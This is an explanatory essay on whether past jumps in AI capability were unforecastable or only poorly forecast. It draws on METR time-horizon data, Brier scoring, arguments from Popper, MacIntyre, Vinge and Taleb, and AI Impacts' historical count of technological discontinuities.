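# Are jumps in AI capability unforecastable, or only poorly forecast?

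## Surprise, poor forecasting and unforecastability

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Some forecasters extrapolate from past progress. Others model the money and computing power that go into AI, or ask informed people for their probabilities. These estimates matter to anyone who has to prepare for an ability before it exists, but their record is mixed. AI systems have several times gained abilities much earlier than most forecasters expected. Many people conclude that such jumps cannot be foreseen, which can mean several different things, each requiring different evidence.

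The research organisation METR tests how long a task an AI model can handle, where length means the time a human expert would need. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability. When the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The median AI expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) expected 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

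Forecasters could have used the three growth rates that METR (2026) had published in January for the 50% horizon. It had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The 80% horizon follows a very similar trend. Starting from 1.5 hours on April 20, these rates give about 3.7, 5.8 and 11 hours for December 31. The panel's medians lie just below the lowest of these figures, and a forecaster who trusted the most recent data would have named a figure three times as high. Yet even the fastest rate does not reach 3.1 hours until late July if growth is counted from April 20, though it does so sooner if growth is counted from the release of the record-holding model. How much of the miss was avoidable depends on which rate and starting date a forecaster had reason to choose in April, and we can't infer that from the surprise itself.

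People often infer unpredictability from surprise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts unpredictability among the factors that make every AI risk worse, and cites a series of surprises as evidence. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. The best score was 50.3%. But nearly all the surprises the paper lists run in the same direction, and forecasters can correct for errors that consistent. In the next year's contest the forecasters were too low again, but the MATH result landed at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, close to the middle. That looks more like poor forecasting than a limit on what anyone could know, although in 2021 nobody yet had the series of errors to learn from.

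### Metrics, scales and trend lines

A *metric* is a number that tracks one aspect of a technology's performance, such as the top speed of an aircraft. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models. METR's benchmark has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it times skilled people on most of the tasks, has the model attempt each one several times, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It averages over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

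Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum, because a large gain in ability then barely moves the score, and a jump can go undetected. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which many leading models scored in the high 80s. Time horizons have no maximum in theory, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

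Exponential growth is easier to read on a *logarithmic scale*, where equal steps multiply the quantity by the same factor, so anything that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line. Forecasters plot time horizons this way, as well as *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. But equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tasks with results from 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model that improves modestly and crosses the 2-to-30-minute range will seem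 to jump on the chart.

*Trend extrapolation* means fitting a curve to a metric's past values and continuing it. This leaves a lot to the forecaster's judgement. METR's three doubling times come from the same series with three different first years, and the forecasts they give differ threefold after eight months. One can test how far to trust a method with a *hindcast*, which means picking a past date, making a forecast using only what was known by then, and comparing it with what happened. The hard part is hiding the later information, because anyone who knows how the spring of 2026 went will feel drawn to the 89-day rate, and if an AI model makes the forecast, its training data may contain the answer.

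### Four verdicts

A jump, or *discontinuity*, is abrupt progress far above the past trend. Researchers measure its size by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. People can make four different claims about whether a past jump could have been foreseen. In each claim, "available evidence" means everything a forecaster could have known on the date of the forecast.

- The jump was *unforecastable in principle* if no use of the available evidence could have beaten a forecast made in ignorance.
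- It was *unforecastable from its own trend* if the metric's past values gave no sign of it, whatever other evidence there may have been. People make a claim of this kind when they call an ability of large language models "emergent", meaning that the scores of smaller models did not predict it.
- It was *forecastable as a rate* if one could estimate the chance of a jump per year, or per attempt, but not which jump would come or when.
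- It was *poorly forecast* if the available evidence supported a better forecast than the ones people made.

A jump can fit more than one of these four descriptions. The combination that causes the most confusion is a jump that can't be predicted from its own trend but is still poorly forecast. For example, suppose a metric has been flat for ten years. A laboratory then announces a design that removes the known bottleneck, publishes its calculations and gives the date of the first test. The test succeeds, and everyone who had looked only at the chart is astonished. The past values gave no sign of the jump, but the announcement did, so a forecaster who ignored it forecast badly.

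Events can also have a known rate but unknowable dates. Physicists can state precisely what fraction of a lump of uranium will decay in a year, but they cannot predict which atom will decay next. People can get rates wrong too. Someone who puts the chance of a jump at zero in a field that has had one about every twenty years is ignoring evidence.

If a jump was unforecastable in principle, the metric's own trend could not have helped predict it, since the trend is part of the available evidence. Unforecastability also almost rules out poor forecasting, because nobody could have improved on ignorance. Forecasters can still do worse than ignorance, for example by declaring a 1% chance with no evidence to support it.

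Unforecastability in principle is also by far the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires ruling out every better forecast that the evidence available at the time could have supported. A long list of people who failed to make such a forecast is only partial evidence that none was possible. Showing that people forecast a jump poorly requires producing just one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI developments in 2025. Their prediction for Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity competition tasks, is a plausible example of poor forecasting. The best score was 35% when they answered, their median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. Based on the few dozen respondents who gave reasons, Epoch AI guesses that part of the error came from not extrapolating the benchmark's existing trend. The same people accurately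 forecast a steep rise on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score there had been 2%, or 24% once OpenAI's o3 model appeared. They forecast 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

A verdict on forecastability also has to specify whether it concerns a jump's occurrence, timing, size or content, because forecasters can get one of these right and another wrong. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI reviewed expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from $4.7 billion to $16 billion. It reached $30.4 billion, so they got the direction right but badly underestimated the size. They were wrong about content when they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high". Many argued that models would struggle to devise truly novel threats,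 and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. But the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and that is how it rose.

### How to score a probability

Forecasts of jumps usually come as probabilities, and a single probability is hard to call right or wrong. Over many questions one can use the *Brier score*. For each question, take the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all *N* questions:

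Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Forecast skill* is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to that of a simple baseline. A skill of zero means the forecaster did as well as the baseline, and a negative skill means the forecaster did worse.

Suppose a technology has five jumps in 100 years, each in a different year. A forecaster who knows only this frequency gives a 5% chance of a jump every year. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.95², or 0.9025, in each of the five jump years and 0.05², or 0.0025, in each of the other 95. The average over the 100 years is 0.0475.

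Now suppose that a warning sign appears in 10 of the 100 years, and that 4 of those 10 have jumps. The fifth jump falls in one of the 90 years without a sign. A second forecaster gives a 40% chance of a jump whenever the sign appears and 1.1% otherwise. The ten warning years contribute 4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4² = 2.4, and the other ninety contribute about 0.99. Dividing the total by 100 gives a score of about 0.034, a skill of about 0.29 over the first forecaster. The second forecaster never put the chance of a jump above 40%, so the four jumps in warning years could look like forecasting failures to somebody who remembered only that the forecaster had said "probably not".

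| What the forecaster says each year | Brier score | Skill against "always 5%" |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | −4.26 |
| Always 0% | 0.050 | −0.05 |
| Always 5% | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 40% after the sign, 1.1% otherwise | 0.034 | 0.29 |
| 100% after the sign, 0% otherwise | 0.070 | −0.47 |

The improvement from "always 50%" to "always 5%" comes from knowing how often jumps happen. Using the sign to judge when a jump is likely improves the score further, to 0.034, but a forecaster who treats the sign as a certainty does worse than one who doesn't know about it. A forecaster who always says 0% is right in 95 years out of 100, so counting correct calls is a poor way to judge forecasts when jumps are rare.

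*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who always says 5% is perfectly calibrated here but has no skill over the historical frequency. For forecasts of a quantity, calibration means that outcomes fall within the stated ranges as often as they should. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will see one outcome in five land above the 80th percentile, so one such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. The "again" in the title is more worrying because it suggests a pattern of underestimates, which would be stronger evidence.

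The worked example overstates the second forecaster's skill, because the 40% and the 1.1% come from the same hundred years they are scored on. If those two probabilities stay fixed and one jump moves from a warning year to a quiet one, the skill drops from 0.29 to 0.12. If a second jump moves too, the skill turns slightly negative. With only five events, a warning sign can easily look useful by luck. A fair test has to fix the probabilities first and then score them on later years, or at least on past years that weren't used to choose them.

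Brier scores from different sets of questions are also not comparable. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and about 0.121 for the general public on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. The first forecaster in the example scores 0.0475 with no insight, because low scores are easy to get when events are rare. For events that happen once, there is nothing to average. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level), and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to it.

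### Hindsight and forgotten false alarms

People usually judge whether a jump was foreseeable by looking back for signs of it, without scoring any forecasts. This makes their judgements prone to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Earlier facts that pointed to the outcome now stand out, and the others are easy to overlook. After the Mythos result, the 89-day doubling time looks like the obvious one to have used, but in April a forecaster also had the 196-day doubling time, which was based on more years of data.

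False alarms make this worse, because people forget them. A historian who studied only the five jump years in the example would find the warning sign before four of them and might conclude that 80% of the jumps had been foreseeable. A forecaster at the time would have seen the sign ten times, with nothing following it six times, so the right estimate of the chance of a jump after the sign was 40%. Calculating that figure requires studying the quiet years too, and hardly anyone writes the history of a year in which a breakthrough failed to happen. AI has had such years. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, in which the experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

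Lists of surprises have the opposite gap, since they leave out the forecasts that came true. Grey and Segerie's list includes FrontierMath because of o3's leap to 25% in late 2024, but a list of surprises would not include the nearly exact forecast of the following year's score.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that if the designers of a forecasting test don't collect good human forecasts when they create it, they cannot collect them later. Past jumps in AI capability often present the same problem. If nobody recorded a probability before a jump, it is very hard to check claims that everyone expected it or that nobody did.

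## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

A proof that jumps in capability are unforecastable in principle would make it unnecessary to search for old forecasts. Several writers have offered arguments that seem to prove this, most of them about history or technology in general. These arguments have little in common, though people cite them for much the same conclusion. An argument can also rule out forecasts of an advance's *content* (what the new idea or design is) without ruling out forecasts of its *date* or its *level* of performance.

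### Knowing today what we will know tomorrow

The oldest of these arguments comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper's target was historicism, the view that social science exists mainly to predict history and can do so by finding the laws or trends beneath it. The preface gives the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
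2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism therefore aims at something impossible.

The first step is too weak to support the third, although it looks safe. As Popper notes, even people who regard ideas as a by-product of material conditions have to accept it. But an outcome can depend strongly on discoveries without depending on which discovery is made. Suppose engineers have six independent ways to make batteries cheaper, each with a 30% chance of working within ten years. A forecaster who predicts that a particular one will work will probably be wrong, yet the chance that at least one works is 88%. A discovery also changes society only once people accept it and use it, which depends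 on needs, budgets and skills that a forecaster can study beforehand.

Popper calls the second step decisive and supports it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." An article on Mises Wire, an economics site, argues that if we could predict a piece of future knowledge, we would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* applies this to the internet, arguing that anyone who had clearly understood in 1957 how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957.

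Popper thought this reasoning was sound but not a logical proof, which he offered in other writings. The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Any attempt succeeds only once the result exists, too late to count as a prediction. The same applies to a group of predictors that predict one another, so no society can scientifically predict its own future state of knowledge. Popper conceded that the argument is rather formal, and that readers might accept its logic but doubt its practical importance.

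The contradiction arises only if the prediction states the result. Suppose a computer is about to test whether a randomly chosen 100-digit number is prime. Before it runs the test, we can predict that the answer will arrive within a second or so, and that the chance of "prime" is about 1 in 230, because that is roughly the share of primes among numbers of that size. Both are predictions about what we will know, and we can make them without knowing the answer now.

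Popper also noted that his argument rules out predicting historical events only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Economists can still test a theory by predicting that certain events will follow under certain conditions. *Can we predict the future course of history?* connects this limit to a distinction made by Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models. Turchin separates scientific predictions, which test a theory, from prophecies, which state unconditionally what will happen. AI researchers make many conditional predictions. For example, they use a *scaling law*, a fitted curve relating a model's performance to its training compute, size or data, to predict how well a model will perform if a laboratory trains it with a given amount of computing power. Popper's argument does not rule out this kind of prediction, but whether the laboratory will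 pay for the training has to be forecast separately.

A warning in a later chapter of the book matters more to people who extrapolate. Popper distinguishes laws from trends, and points out that a trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade. A trend continues only while the conditions that sustain it do, so however long it has lasted, a forecaster has to ask what those conditions are and whether they will continue.

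Gordon Moore's forecast for computer chips shows how much can still be predicted. In 1965, Moore expected the number of components on the most economical chip to grow from about 60 to 65,000 by 1975, and the cost per component to fall to a tenth by 1970. He could not have designed the chips of 1975, but the densest ones came close to the number he predicted. Sarma and colleagues count Moore's Law among the cases where extrapolation has worked reasonably well. They also note that the industry adopted it as a baseline for planning, and that Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some of its later accuracy therefore came from companies working to keep up with it. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect" and discussed it as a reason why social predictions might be inexact, but here it probably made the forecast more accurate.

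### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the point about content with a story he credits to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first speaker describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because describing it has already amounted to inventing it.

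MacIntyre argues that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that if the invention consists mainly of a radically new concept, saying what it is amounts to inventing it. He concludes that the idea of predicting a radical conceptual innovation is incoherent.

One objection to the first premise is that a forecaster can describe an invention by its effects. The Stone Age speaker could have predicted that within ten years one person would move a load that then took four. Sledges, rollers, wheels or tame oxen could each have made the prediction true, and the speaker need not have thought of any of them. The second premise applies to fewer inventions than one might expect, because thinking of an invention is often easier than building it. People wrote about flying machines for centuries before anyone built one that worked. Sarma and colleagues note that science fiction explored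 cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy before they became real. These writers had already supplied the concepts, in MacIntyre's sense, but not when the real versions would arrive or how good they would be, which is what most forecasts are about.

A benchmark is also a description written in advance, usually of something that AI models cannot yet do well, so forecasting a score on it requires no new concept. Grey and Segerie report that in Jacob Steinhardt's second forecasting contest, GPT-4's score on MMLU fell at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast. Steinhardt forecast the score well without knowing GPT-4's design, which OpenAI has never published.

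MacIntyre's argument does apply to abilities that nobody has thought to describe. No benchmark measures them, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, and no survey covers them. At most, a forecaster can give a probability that an important ability will appear that no current test measures.

MacIntyre is less sceptical about predicting dates than the story suggests. The same chapter lists regularities that make social life partly predictable, one of which is that a well-defined problem is more likely to be solved early if more qualified scientists work on it. Forecasters who model the money, people and computing power going into AI rely on something similar. This regularity is less help when nobody has managed to define the problem, and AI researchers disagree about whether they face such a problem. Sarma and colleagues report that some researchers expect scaling up existing methods to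 be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. Others think it will take new architectures, and some of these add that current systems cannot make the conceptual leaps needed to invent them. MacIntyre's argument affects only the details if scaling is enough, but if new architectures are needed, the date depends on ideas that nobody can yet state, and the argument makes it much harder to forecast.

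### Minds greater than ours

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), gave a different reason for expecting forecasts to fail. He thought technology would produce minds more intelligent than humans within thirty years. These minds would drive progress much faster than people can, and would probably create still more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge called the event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". He wrote that science fiction writers who try to work out what technology will allow had already begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

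Yet Vinge wrote in the essay that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous few decades, so he was extrapolating a trend to date the event that is supposed to end such extrapolation. He was less sure of the exact moment, and thought the trigger would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved.

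The essay also describes what people would see if the prediction were wrong. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that computers fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware growth would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex design work.

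So Vinge's argument gives no reason to stop forecasting in the years before such minds exist. It relies on forecasts for those years, and they can be wrong. Vinge quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s thought it more probable than not that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. Vinge also cites the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

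There may be no clear point beyond which forecasting becomes impossible, because AI can speed up research before it surpasses researchers. A forecast that covers that period has to include an estimate of how large the effect will be. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson that calculates how fast AI improves once it does part of the research, given assumptions about how easily it replaces human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how much more efficient training becomes. Under a wide range of assumptions, the model puts the time from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can fully replace researchers at a few years. The result depends mostly on the assumptions about automation, and nobody knows the right values well. The forecast is therefore very uncertain, but it still narrows the possibilities more than having no model would. Other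 researchers expect bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory to slow progress for a decade or more, whatever AI contributes.

For the time after the singularity, Vinge's reasoning is that we cannot predict what a greater mind will do, because we would need to be as clever as it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied in essays published in 2008 with a comparison to chess. A weak player facing the world champion cannot predict the champion's moves, since anyone who could would play equally well. But the weak player can predict the result with great confidence. The Elo rating system, which chess federations use, even puts a number on it. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

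Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula uses only ratings, which come from past results, and contains nothing about the moves.

The reply refutes the claim that greater intelligence makes everything about an outcome unpredictable. It works less well outside chess, because in chess everybody knows what counts as winning. If we don't know what a greater mind wants, we can infer from its superiority only that it will probably get what it wants. If two such minds compete, we can't infer which will win from the fact that both surpass humans. Ratings also summarise games already played, and a mind that does not exist yet has no record. A forecaster can still predict that greater-than-human systems would outperform people on a benchmark with a fixed scoring rule. Predicting what society would look like a year later is far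 harder, and Vinge offered only analogies, such as the rise of humankind.

### Rare events and short records

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, makes a statistical argument in *The Black Swan* (2007). He defines a black swan as an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme effect, and that people explain afterwards as if it had been predictable. His best-known example is a turkey that a farmer feeds for a thousand days. Each meal makes the turkey more confident that humans are friendly, so its confidence is highest just before the farmer kills it.

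The argument is roughly that in some fields a few rare events account for most of the total effect. A short record will often contain none of them, or only small ones, so risk estimates based on past frequencies will usually be too low.

Suppose jumps in AI capability occur independently, with the same unknown chance every year, and *n* years pass without one. At the usual 95% confidence level, this record rules out only yearly chances above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That limit is about 26% after ten years, 10% after thirty and 3% after a hundred. Most AI benchmarks have existed for less than ten years, so a smooth curve on one of them is weak evidence that jumps are rare.

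The size of a jump is even harder to predict. Suppose the chance of a jump larger than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*α*), a power law. If the next jump breaks the record, its average size will be *α*/(*α* − 1) times the old record. With *α* = 3 that is 1.5 times, but with *α* = 1.1 it is 11 times. And *α* is hard to estimate from a few cases. With 25 past jumps the standard error is about a fifth of *α*, so an estimate of 1.1 is consistent with values of 1 or below, where the average is infinite. How often jumps break the record is much easier to predict. If the jumps are independent and all follow the same pattern, the chance that the next one will be larger than all 25 before it is 1 in 26, whatever *α* is.

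Whether AI capability follows such a pattern is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on the metric. No single result can be far larger than all the others on a test with a maximum score, but one could be in a series of time horizons or revenues. Taleb also says that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, since the turkey's death does not surprise the butcher. Nobody could have predicted the death from the turkey's own record, but someone who saw the farmer's calendar could have. In the terms used earlier, the death was unforecastable from its own trend, which is a much weaker claim than saying it was unforecastable in principle.

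Taleb takes up Popper's argument too, and restates it with a rule of probability called the *law of iterated expectations*. If *X* is the quantity in question, then

E_today[E_tomorrow[*X*]] = E_today[*X*]

Under this law, today's best guess of tomorrow's estimate must equal today's estimate. A forecaster who expects to raise a figure next month should raise it now. People therefore can't know in advance which way new evidence will move their estimates, but the law can also be used to test forecasters. If they use their evidence well, their surprises should go in both directions over a long enough run. The one-sided run of surprises about AI therefore counts against the forecasters.

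### Statements about AI today

Writers on AI today rarely claim that its progress is unforecastable in principle, even when their wording suggests it. Grey and Segerie list surprises under the heading "Unpredictability", but they claim only that forecasting is difficult. They quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who says that the accelerating progress "completely caught me off guard". Hofstadter is reporting surprise, and his earlier forecast, that human-like AI was hundreds of years away, had been unusually cautious.

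The best example for this argument is ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning designed to resist memorisation. The score rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, and then OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% that December. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have missed this jump. This supports the claim that the jump was unforecastable from those scores alone, but it doesn't show whether other evidence would have helped.

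Sarma and colleagues sound more absolute in their 2026 review: "Trend extrapolation assumes continuity; it cannot predict discontinuities (breakthroughs or plateaus)". This claim is about only one method, and it is almost true by definition, because a smoothly continued curve contains no break. A forecaster can partly fix this limitation by adding a yearly chance of a jump to the curve, which widens the range of outcomes but does not predict when a jump will come.

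Elsewhere the review assumes that some discontinuities give warning. It says the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and potential discontinuities is how much AI systems speed up AI research, and it asks laboratories to monitor this. If discontinuities were unforecastable in principle, no indicator could give advance warning of them. But much of the relevant data is private, so outsiders may miss a warning that people inside a laboratory can see.

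Sarma and colleagues also discuss two deeper objections. One is that AI abilities are so uneven that "when will AGI arrive?" may have no clear answer. The other is that the field may be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers disagree on what counts as evidence, and more data may not settle their disputes. Both would make a single forecast arrival date hard to interpret, but they matter much less for forecasts of a defined score, cost or task length. Sarma and colleagues respond by tracking several capabilities separately and treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. They also suggest setting triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that span several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

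## How discontinuities are measured and how common they have been

None of these arguments rules out forecasting how often jumps happen. The simplest useful forecast is the historical frequency, which requires a count of past jumps. Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, counted jumps in past technologies. They wanted a starting estimate of how likely AI is to progress in jumps, which they could then adjust for how AI differs from those technologies.

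### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) started from possible examples of discontinuities, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each example, it chose a metric that the invention should have affected, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and collected past values. At each value, in order, it estimated the rate of progress up to that point and calculated how long that rate would have taken to produce the latest gain.

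In their own example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general,

Discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value

If the metric grows exponentially, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values. Growth of a third of a percent a year also adds 2 units a year at a level of 600, but on that trend the jump to 800 is a discontinuity of about 81 years.

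AI Impacts calls a discontinuity *moderate* if it is between 10 and 100 years and *large* if it is at least 100 years. It calls a discontinuity *robust* if a researcher judges that the new value is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Many historical records are sparse or erratic, so the best-fitting line can be mostly guesswork, and a value far above it is then not very surprising.

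The size of a discontinuity in years depends as much on how slow the old trend was as on how big the gain is. Columbus's second voyage crossed the Atlantic at 5.8 knots and counts as a discontinuity of 1,465 years in the speed of delivering a military payload. The first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) reached about 10,000 knots but counts as only about 500 years, because speeds had been rising quickly before it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* also points out that if a metric stalls for a century and then jumps to where its earlier trend would have put it, the discontinuity is zero.

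By this measure, most surprises in AI are tiny. When METR's time horizons were doubling every 196 days, a model would have had to beat the previous record by a factor of about 400,000 to be ten years ahead of the trend. The rise from 1.5 to 3.1 hours that exceeded forecasts in spring 2026 was worth about seven months of progress at that rate, so forecasts can often be wrong even when there are no discontinuities.

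### What the count found

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden changes. It then investigated 38 trends in 21 areas, mostly those for which it could find data.

| | 10 years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
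| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

There are fewer events than discontinuities because one event can affect several metrics. Ten events caused all 14 of the large, robust discontinuities:

| Event | Metric | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
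| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 for payloads |
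| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First ICBM, 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the rate of large, robust discontinuities at about 0.1% per trend per year, so someone who followed a hundred such trends for ten years would expect to see one. These discontinuities made up 1.4% of new data points but accounted for 14% of total progress. A forecaster who always extrapolated would therefore have rarely encountered one, but would still have missed about a seventh of the progress. These figures don't show whether anyone could have foreseen the discontinuities.

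The 0.1% is the average of the rates for each trend. Pooling the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02% a year, because a few trends include thousands of years of sparse ancient records.

The way the researchers chose the trends pushes all these figures up. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trends have had a jump. People remember jumps, so they suggest half of those 50 but only one in twenty of the other 950. The resulting list has 25 trends with a jump and about 48 without, so 34% of the listed trends have had a jump. That is close to the 32% that AI Impacts found, although the true share in this example is 5%.

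AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The true rate could be higher, since the researchers looked at some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it. They also excluded any value with fewer than two earlier ones to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats a metric's first rise from zero separately, because every metric that starts at zero has to leave it once. The 0.1% figure therefore doesn't cover the first appearance of a new ability.

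### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The SS Great Eastern, an iron steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was 211 metres long and about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat in 1858. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships, so its *Historic trends in ship size* compares the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This seems reasonable, because three years earlier the world's largest ship was only slightly bigger than the largest warship.

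AI Impacts normally assumes that progress is linear or exponential unless the data are very clearly something else. On that assumption, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead in tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead in weight. But warships had been growing in a way that better fits a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper and steeper and reaches infinity at a definite date:

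Tonnage = (1 / (*c* × year + *d*))^(1/3)

With the constants *c* and *d* that fit the warships, the denominator reaches zero in about 1869, when the curve predicts ships of unlimited size. The Great Eastern was therefore only 11 to 13 years ahead of this trend, and even a much larger ship could hardly have been further ahead.

The hyperbola fits the growth of warships up to about 1860 well, but it would have forecast later growth very badly. The largest warship in the series, from 1876, measured less than 9,000 tons, against about 23,000 for the Great Eastern, and nobody built a ship longer than the Great Eastern until 1899. A forecaster in 1858 could not have known how ships would develop, but had good reason to distrust a curve that predicted infinitely large ships within eleven years.

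The measured size of a discontinuity also depends on the year the trend starts. The figure of 416 years uses the average growth of warship tonnage since 1637, about 0.4% a year. Growth since 1804 had been about 0.8% a year, and at that rate the Great Eastern was roughly 210 years ahead of the trend. That would still count as a large discontinuity.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who investigated the ship independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, found that its record for length stood for 41 years, about a tenth of what the old trend in tonnage implied. This count shows how early the ship was, but nobody can make it until the record is broken.

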